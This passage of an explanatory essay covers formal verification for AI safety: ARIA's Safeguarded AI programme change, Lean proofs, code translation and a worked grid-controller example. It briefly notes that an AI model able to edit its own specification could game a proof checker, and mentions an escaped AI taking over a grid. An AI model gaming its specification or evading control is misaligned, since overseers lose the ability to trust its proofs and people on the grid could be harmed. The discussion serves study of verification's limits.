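David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme is the largest test of these ideas to have changed direction so far. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview with Dalrymple, explains why the programme dropped one of its main investments.

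The programme had been about to choose a machine-learning research team to develop the special AI capabilities its method would need. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. Ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he had expected when he designed the programme, so he now thought many of those capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA stopped the selection.

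The new plan kept and broadened the programme's work on mathematical tools, which had focused narrowly on controllers for physical systems. That work now covers software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and even some informal knowledge. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall to secure connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for these connections but now often use the internet, where AI gives more people the means to attack them. He cites an American research programme called HACMS as evidence from a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure.

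ARIA says its conviction in the overall vision hasn't changed. Dalrymple made the move because he wanted an impact sooner and feedback comes much faster in information technology. But the move also shifts the programme's specifications from physical systems to software, where needs are easier to express in mathematics, so a faithful specification is more likely.

The interview also shows how easy it is to overestimate a proof checker. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models on the new tools, and argues that a trusted checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because the model must prove its program correct for all cases. This is true when someone else has fixed the specification. The bus fare example shows what may happen if the model can write or edit the specification too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) concludes that reviewing and testing specifications is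 "more important than ever" now that AI writes the proofs, and advises special care before letting AI work on both specifications and proofs.

### Narrower theorems

Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple all recommend starting with narrow properties, such as that nobody can log into a computer without credentials, that an AI chip works only in a certain place or for a limited time, or that a chip can be turned off remotely. Proving these looks much more achievable than proving that an AI system won't cause harm.

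In the best cases, the specification exists before the proof and people other than the prover have read it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents took a little under two weeks to complete a Lean proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. A separate tool confirmed that the statement they proved matches the one already in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean. This comparison guards against the agents having proved an easier statement. It works so well here because the theorem is one line long, mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries, and it involves no sensors, users or attackers.

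A translation can also be checked against an existing reference, the original. The company Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. It estimates that this took about two days of human effort and would have taken 2.75 years by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for moving old programs from C into a safer language such as Rust. The specification would be that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole. Nobody has to write down what the program is for, but the new program inherits every error in the old one, such as a wrong fare or a missing rule, except the kinds of security hole that the specification rules out.

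A more ambitious proposal has AI infer from old code what it was intended to do and then write a bug-free replacement. An AI that reads `if age > 65` in the bus company's program can't tell whether the company intended that condition. Dalrymple and colleagues do include the people concerned in drawing up the specification, and the method would be hard to defend without their involvement.

A proof of a narrow property can be mistaken for a proof of a broader one. Dalrymple and colleagues count a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easy early projects. Its specification could be a list of those pathogens. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a system that rejects any sequence that could be used to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. That specification needs a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and biologists don't have a complete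 one. A manufacturer that had proved only the first property could easily advertise the second.

Work on the narrow kind is under way. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project, conceived and funded by the research organisation RAND, to show that AI-assisted proof can handle the old C code inside critical infrastructure. The team hopes to cut the work from years to days, and says it has yet to show that this works at scale. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends data centres that protect AI models from theft by foreign states, and combines formal methods with strict partitions and data links that physically carry traffic in only one direction. The one-way links are a conservative design, since nobody has to foresee which messages an attacker might send in the forbidden direction.

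### A provably safe grid controller

Electricity grids come up often in these debates. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong post, suggests that hardening the power grid more than would otherwise be worth the money might make it harder for an AI that had escaped its owners to take over. A vendor might offer a grid operator an AI controller that is "provably safe".

The operator asks for the exact theorem and its assumptions, and receives this: after the loss of any one power station, the controller keeps the grid's frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and no line carries more than its rated current.

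People need electricity to stay on, especially in hospitals, without anyone getting hurt or equipment being damaged. The grid's frequency matters to them only indirectly. It falls when demand exceeds supply, and if it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, causing a widespread blackout.

**The world model.** When a station fails, the spinning turbines in the other stations slow down gradually, which buys time. The frequency falls at a rate of

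50 × missing power / (2 × H × capacity)

hertz per second. H measures the energy stored in the turbines, as the number of seconds for which it could supply the grid's full capacity. In this example the capacity is 40 gigawatts, the largest station supplies 1 gigawatt, H is 5 seconds, and the controller can replace the missing power from batteries in 3 seconds.

| Situation | Rate of fall | Time until 49.5 hertz | Is 3 seconds enough? |
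|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 0.125 hertz per second | 4 seconds | Yes |
| Solar panels replace half the turbines, H = 2.5 | 0.25 hertz per second | 2 seconds | No |
| Two stations fail together, 1.8 gigawatts | 0.225 hertz per second | 2.2 seconds | No |

The second row has the same problem as the zoo's worn damper. The theorem stops applying once H falls below 3.75 seconds, but the operator can estimate H continuously and so can monitor this assumption. The third row is harder because a storm or a cyberattack can take out two stations at once, and the theorem covers the loss of only one.

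The specification never mentions customers, so a power grid controller could satisfy it by disconnecting a city to keep the frequency steady. A controller that also minimises costs might do this often, because batteries are expensive. The vendor could add a rule that at most 1% of demand may be cut off. But 1% of a 40-gigawatt demand is 400 megawatts, and a large hospital might use only 5 megawatts, so the rule would still allow the controller to cut off a hospital.

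Maintenance crews present a worse problem. They switch off a line before working on it. If a neighbouring line is close to its limit, reconnecting the idle line is a very effective way to relieve it, and a controller that searches for ways to relieve lines will find it. Doing so would electrocute the crew while keeping every current and frequency within bounds. The conservative rule is that the controller can never reconnect a line that a person has disconnected, preferably enforced by a physical lock on the switch. The operator gives up a little capacity under this rule. The vendor's mathematicians might never think of it, though a control-room engineer probably would in the first meeting.

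**The trusted base.** The proof assumes that the checker, the compiler and the hardware work correctly, that the frequency sensors are right, that the batteries respond in 3 seconds and that switches open when told to. A verified firewall of the kind ARIA has in mind would support the further assumption that nobody tampers with messages between the control room and the switches. The firewall wouldn't help if an intruder controlled a computer in the control room, because the intruder's messages would be authentic. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) asks assessors to check for a traceable list of assumptions and for coverage of the critical properties. The vendor could do well on the list of assumptions but would fail on coverage.

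Stated accurately, the claim is that the controller keeps the frequency above 49.5 hertz and the lines within their ratings after the loss of one station of up to 1 gigawatt, as long as H is at least 3.75 seconds and the sensors, batteries and switches work as described. This is useful to an operator because it covers every moment at which a station might fail and every combination of loads in the model, far more than anyone could test on a live grid. It is a reason to trust the controller with the batteries, but not to let it operate the switches on a line where people are working.
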